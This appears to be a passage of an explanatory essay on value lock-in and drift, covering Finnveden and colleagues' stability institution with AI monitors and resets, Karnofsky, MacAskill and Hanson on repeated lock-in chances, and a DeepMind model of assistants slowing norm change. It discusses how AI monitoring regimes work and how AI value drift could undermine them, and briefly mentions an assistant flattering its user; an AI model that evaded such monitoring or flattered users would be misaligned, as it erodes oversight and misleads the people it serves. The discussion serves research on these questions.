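The institution would also need enough power to exclude rivals. A competitor that let its AI systems learn freely would probably adapt faster than one that kept resetting them. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. They calculate that it would have the resources to assign an AI system to watch every person, though they think this is far more than it would need. It would have to control access to powerful weapons, stop others from leaving for space to build a rival civilisation, and possibly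 limit the spread of some ideas. It might also have to ban AI systems more capable than its own, since its monitors might not understand what those systems were doing. Finnveden and colleagues are mainly unsure about cyberattacks, which might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

Finnveden and colleagues say that stability might need much less effort than this, and that they describe such elaborate measures to show that stability is feasible even if it requires them. But if AI systems with implicit values do drift, the proposal makes lock-in look like a large project that people could attempt rather than something that would happen to them.

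Even if the project succeeded, it might greatly harm the AI systems themselves. Finnveden and colleagues write that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. AI systems could also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In that case, an institution that started thousands of copies, questioned them and erased them might be a moral catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues leave the question open, because what harms an AI system could be very different from what harms a person, and it may be possible to design systems that these measures wouldn't hurt. They analyse the measures anyway because unscrupulous people might use them.

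## A society that drifts until someone fixes its values

Building an institution that cancels drift takes deliberate effort, and people may not make that effort when capable AI arrives. The values of the AI systems, and of the society that relies on them, might then keep drifting. But somebody could fix the society's values in place in a later century, so drift may only delay lock-in.

### Repeated chances

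Karnofsky's November 2021 essay gives a reason to expect this. A society open to change keeps getting more chances to choose lock-in, and a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely. He also imagines people who live as software and think much faster than we do, so a great deal of history could fit into this century.

Suppose an open society has a 5% chance of locking in its values in any given decade. The chance that it has done so within 500 years is

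$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The 5% is made up, but a smaller number would mostly lengthen the wait. At 1% per decade, the cumulative chance would reach 90% after about 2,300 years.

A locked society might also reopen. If $a$ is the chance per decade that an open society locks in its values, and $b$ is the chance that a locked one reopens, the share of time it spends locked eventually settles at

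$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.001} \approx 0.98$$

with a reopening chance of 0.1% per decade. Open periods would last 200 years on average and locked ones 10,000 years. That is still too short to count as lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues, who require at least millions of years. For locked periods to average a million years, reopening would have to be a hundred times rarer.

### What drift adds

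To include values in the calculation, we can place them on a line, scaled so that two large political parties of today are 1 apart. Each decade the society's values take a random step of typical size 0.1, equally likely in either direction, until someone freezes them. With a 5% chance of freezing per decade, this takes 20 decades on average, and the standard deviation of the frozen values is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.05}} \approx 0.45$$

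So the values would typically freeze almost half a party-width from where they started, and in about 4% of cases more than a full party-width away.

The later someone freezes the values, the harder they are to predict. The typical distance is 0.1 if the freeze comes after one decade, 0.7 after 500 years and 1.4 after 2,000 years. In this calculation, random drift makes it harder to know in advance which values a society will be stuck with, but it doesn't protect the society from lock-in.

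Drift could even cause lock-in, because a society's desire for permanence may also drift. Suppose a society would start to fix its values if that desire grew by 1 on a similar scale. If the desire changes by random steps of 0.1 per decade, it has a 50% chance of growing that much within about 2,200 years, and it eventually will unless something pulls it back. A closed line of AI models can also end up with a fixed value by chance, without anyone having to choose it.

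The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares society to molten glass, which may set in a beautiful or a deformed shape, or shatter, depending on what happens while it is hot. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that this relies on contentious claims, including that society is fairly easy to shape now and that history tends to go from flexible to rigid. The calculation above assumes that an open society stays equally flexible for as long as it is open, so it doesn't need the second claim.

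### Whether locked values would stay locked

The 98% figure depends heavily on how rarely locked societies reopen. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that every past totalitarian regime eventually succumbed to outside forces, internal resistance or value drift. If such regimes lasted 50 years on average, each would have about a 20% chance of ending per decade, and a society would be locked only 20% of the time. So the argument assumes that technology could make a lock-in about 200 times as durable as those regimes.

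Karnofsky tries to make this plausible by explaining why past rulers failed. Rulers died, and new generations replaced the people they had governed. Governments couldn't monitor everything, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these causes. It might also make lock-in more attractive, since a society that has made most of its possible improvements has less to lose by stopping further change.

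However, drift in the AI systems that run a locked society could reopen it. If the values of the systems that command the police gradually drift away from the ruling ideology, the lock-in may end as earlier regimes did. A low reopening rate therefore requires either something like the election institution's resets and reviews or AI systems whose values don't drift.

A regime might not need these at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes what he calls lock-in escape velocity. A world government secures its power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty, which it uses to secure another forty. Suppose it has a 50% chance of falling in the first period, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third, and so on. The chance that it never falls is

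$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \dots \approx 0.29$$

This regime has a 29% chance of lasting forever, even though it starts with a 50% chance of ending in the first period. The calculation with a constant reopening rate would not show this, because under a constant rate a regime that has lasted a thousand years is no more secure than a new one.

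MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the objection that the effects of present actions will eventually "wash out". He grants that civilisation has been in flux so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He expects the variance in how good the future will be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If our present uncertainty had a standard deviation of 30 points on some scale, that would reduce it to about 24. So he thinks a lot may be settled soon, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

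### Competition

Even a government with complete control at home can lose a war. Hanson (2021) criticised Karnofsky's earlier essays partly on these grounds in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubted that governments would gain much even from reading the surface thoughts of people who live as software. Rebels could talk indirectly, and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves. He was more worried that such people would crowd into one or a few big cities, which would make a world government more likely.

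In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that lock-in is plausible only if one government covers the whole civilisation or local governments can defend themselves so easily that nobody can replace them. He thought that anyone who predicts lock-in has to show that one of these conditions is likely. He also thought it makes little difference whether people are digital. He objects to the low reopening rate because locking in values puts a society at a disadvantage, and rivals will conquer or outgrow it.

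The cost can be small and still matter. If an open society's economy grows by 2.1% a year and a locked one's by 2%, the open economy will be about 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years, relative to where they started, and over 130 times as large after 5,000. (Growth can't continue at such rates for that long, and the advantage would stop building up once both had reached the limits of technology and resources.)

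Someone, apparently Karnofsky, replied in the comments that a society might be able to lock in some things without losing much competitiveness. Modern states, for example, have differed greatly in ideology and respect for human rights while staying economically and militarily competitive with each other. A society of digital people could also reset its members' minds regularly but keep the results of their research. This seems right for values that have little effect on production or war, such as which religion a government favours, but it's less convincing for values that restrict what people may invent or how hard they may work.

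Karnofsky also suggests three ways in which competition between societies might end:

- The first country to develop advanced AI, even by a few months, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and take over.
- The major powers could foresee this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

### When selection gives the walk a direction

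If competition continues, it may also make values more likely to move in one direction. In the calculation, values were equally likely to move either way, but societies with some values may grow faster, win more wars or attract more imitators. If this adds 0.02 per decade in one direction to each decade's random step of 0.1, then after 500 years values will have moved 1 in the favoured direction on average, with a random spread of 0.7. After 5,000 years they will have moved 10 on average, with a random spread of only 2.2. An observer who knew which values competition favoured could predict the outcome fairly well, and the direction of change would be more certain the longer the society waited to fix its values.

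In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, Hanson says the book confuses two processes that could stop values from changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid change, or decentralised competition in a stable environment could gradually make the fittest values the most common. He is sceptical of the takeover because firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change, and software doesn't die but still "rots". He also expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

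The second process would count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition if it permanently narrowed the range of values, even though nobody would have chosen the result. Competition is therefore an objection to Karnofsky's idea of repeated choices, but not necessarily to lock-in.

Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while there is strong competition or a lot of random drift. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states should arise. He thinks technological and economic change has mattered more than drift over long periods. He estimates that without that change, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as they did. Random cultural differences can still last, and he gives the example of Europe being mostly Christian,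 and the Middle East mostly Muslim, for over a thousand years.

He adds that random drift might become relatively more important if selection weakened, as could happen under a world government that had no rivals but had not locked in its values. Such a government would fit the random-walk calculation better than any society in history.

### Three futures

Karnofsky sorts the possibilities into three broad futures. In the first, full discretionary lock-in, governments fix whatever features of their societies they like. In the second, predictable competitive dynamics, military competition continues and ambitious, aggressive and hard-working beings come to fill most of the galaxy. In the third, true dynamism, important events remain unpredictable.

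The repeated-chances calculation leads to the first future. The second requires selection strong enough to outweigh both random steps and attempts to freeze values. The third requires that lock-in remain very unlikely or reopening remain common, and that selection not push everyone towards the same values. Karnofsky suggests that people might have to preserve true dynamism deliberately, by preventing the other two futures and enforcing some diversity or even randomness.

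He thinks this century could be the most important of all if it decides which of the three we get, even if the answer is true dynamism. Suppose all three were equally likely now, and society then adopted rules that guaranteed openness. Adopting those rules would have been one of the most consequential events in history, because either of the other two outcomes could have happened instead.

### Rules that keep change open

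A society that wanted to stay open would have to reduce the 5% chance of lock-in per decade and keep it low. If it cut the chance to 0.1%, and a locked society had the same chance of reopening, it would be locked half the time in the long run. If the chance started at 5% but halved every century, the total chance of ever locking in would be about 53%, no matter how long the society lasted. So repeated chances of lock-in don't make it inevitable if a society reduces the risk quickly enough.

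But the rules have to survive too. If the society has a 2% chance per decade of abandoning them, they last only about 500 years on average, and once they are gone the chance of lock-in rises again. In his book, MacAskill calls a version of this problem the lock-in paradox, because some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He proposes a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He also supports political experiments, free speech and limits on any one country's population.

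Hanson's review objects that a central power strong enough to protect the long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself fix values in place. A rule intended to lower the calculation's chance of lock-in could therefore raise it. *Stable totalitarianism* raises the similar concern that a totalitarian group could capture worldwide bodies set up to monitor other dangers, though it describes such outcomes as not particularly likely.

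MacAskill's proposal in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* needs less power at the start. The country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, then decide whether it needed longer. Or it could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution that would expire after a year. Each short period of reflection might convince people that they need another.

A commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that adopting constitutions for longer and longer periods might be a gradual slide into lock-in. He also noted that the government that entrenches itself wants the same thing throughout, whereas the people who reflect may change their minds about whether to continue reflecting. Another commenter thought that people who favour fast technological progress might oppose even a one-month pause if they expected it to get longer.

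### Whether drift is to be feared or welcomed

How much effort to put into openness or stability depends on whether we expect values to get better or worse. Hanson discussed this in recorded conversations with Katja Grace, who made the objection about paperclips and staples, and with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Frank Lantz paraphrases the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson answers that human values have already changed greatly in matters such as religion, family and work. He says we let our children partly choose what to become, and asks why we shouldn't let later descendants do the same. He thinks it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had tried to decide what all future computers could be like. He fears that humanity will prevent change so thoroughly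 that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays.

Mowshowitz puts more weight on what past and present humans share. He expects that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after the initial shock, would see a lot of good in the modern world, and he himself would mostly accept a galaxy run by the values of China in 2000 BC. He thinks this confidence depends on human biology, so he doesn't extend it to AI. Hanson expects AI systems to inherit many human values, since developers train them on human behaviour and customers prefer them that way. That might be true of the first systems but no longer true after thousands of years of drift.

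We can make part of this disagreement more precise. Suppose there is a best point on the line of values, the society is a distance $d$ from it, and the harm is $d^2$. Random drift with variance $V$ changes the expected harm to

$$d^2 + V$$

So random drift makes things worse on average wherever the society starts. A step away from the best point is as likely as a step towards it, and does more harm than the step towards it does good. Hope for moral improvement has to rest on reflective change, or on selection that happens to favour better values.

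Suppose the harm from a society's values is the square of their distance from the right ones. Suppose also that openness lets the society close half that distance through argument and experience, but adds random drift with a variance of 0.2. If the society starts at a distance of 1, the expected harm falls from 1 to 0.45. If it starts at 0.3, the expected harm rises from 0.09 to 0.22. People who think present values are nearly right therefore have more reason to fear drift than people who suspect serious errors.

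This assumes that a best point exists and that reflection moves society towards it. Hanson doubts that people know which of their values are fundamental, and he thinks arguments have rarely been a major cause of value change. If he is right, keeping society open mostly gives us values that suit later circumstances, and those values may or may not be better.

MacAskill is more hopeful about reflection. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, a podcast host, he argued that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent the errors we can't yet see. In his essay for Forethought, he adds that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' convictions, much as the physicist Max Planck thought science advances when older scientists die. If people can design their successors' preferences, this source of progress may disappear even without a dictator.

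Another possibility is to keep values fairly stable at first and decide about drift later. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks it is worth understanding value drift in detail before allowing much of it, but admits that this risks stifling the future permanently. If civilisation could last a billion years, waiting a million would take only 0.1% of that time. But a society that kept its values fixed for a million years would need much the same technology as one that meant to fix them forever, and it might not want to let them change at the end.

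### Holding norms back without a stable AI

Values can also become harder to change even when no AI has a fixed goal and nobody decides to freeze them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. In the model, everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns their values from their past behaviour. For example, someone may be having doubts about eating meat while their assistant, which has learned from years of requests for beef recipes, keeps planning dinners around beef.

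The model represents a person's values $V$, the assistant's picture of them $M$, and the values that would work best in present conditions $E$ as points in a space with many dimensions. At each step, the assistant updates its picture at a rate $\lambda$, and the person moves towards both $M$ and $E$:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

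Here $w$ is how quickly people learn from their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", though in practice it measures how much the assistant influences its user. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends.

If conditions change steadily by an amount $v$ per step, a single person's values end up lagging behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

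With the model's usual settings ($v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), the lag is 0.08, twice the lag without the assistant. If the assistant has five times the influence, the lag rises to 0.24. If it instead learns five times as fast, the lag falls to about 0.05. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt as people change.

People in the model don't notice the problem, because they judge an assistant by how well it matches their own values. The gap between person and assistant is only $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, however far both have fallen behind, and with a gap that small, people in the model use the assistant more than 99% of the time. An assistant that flatters its user would make the gap even harder to notice.

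Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in conditions. Populations strongly influenced by their assistants took much longer to recover, especially when the assistants learned slowly. In one run of 150 steps with an extreme shock, a weakly influenced population recovered quickly, while a strongly influenced one stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but the equations for a single person imply a delay rather than a permanent trap. After a single shock, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 30 steps when influence is 0.1 and about every 90 steps when it is 0.5. The strongly influenced population might therefore have recovered in a longer run.

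So the model is better evidence for slower change than for lock-in. The assistant's pull would also slow random drift. With the usual settings, and nothing else acting on a person's values, a chance shift would end up half as large. In the earlier calculation, this would make the steps smaller but wouldn't change the chance that somebody freezes the values.

The model is also theoretical, and in it the best values are those that suit present conditions. If conditions rewarded people for reporting their neighbours to the police, an assistant that held on to society's older values would count as a harmful influence in the model. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no such ethical claim, and that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.
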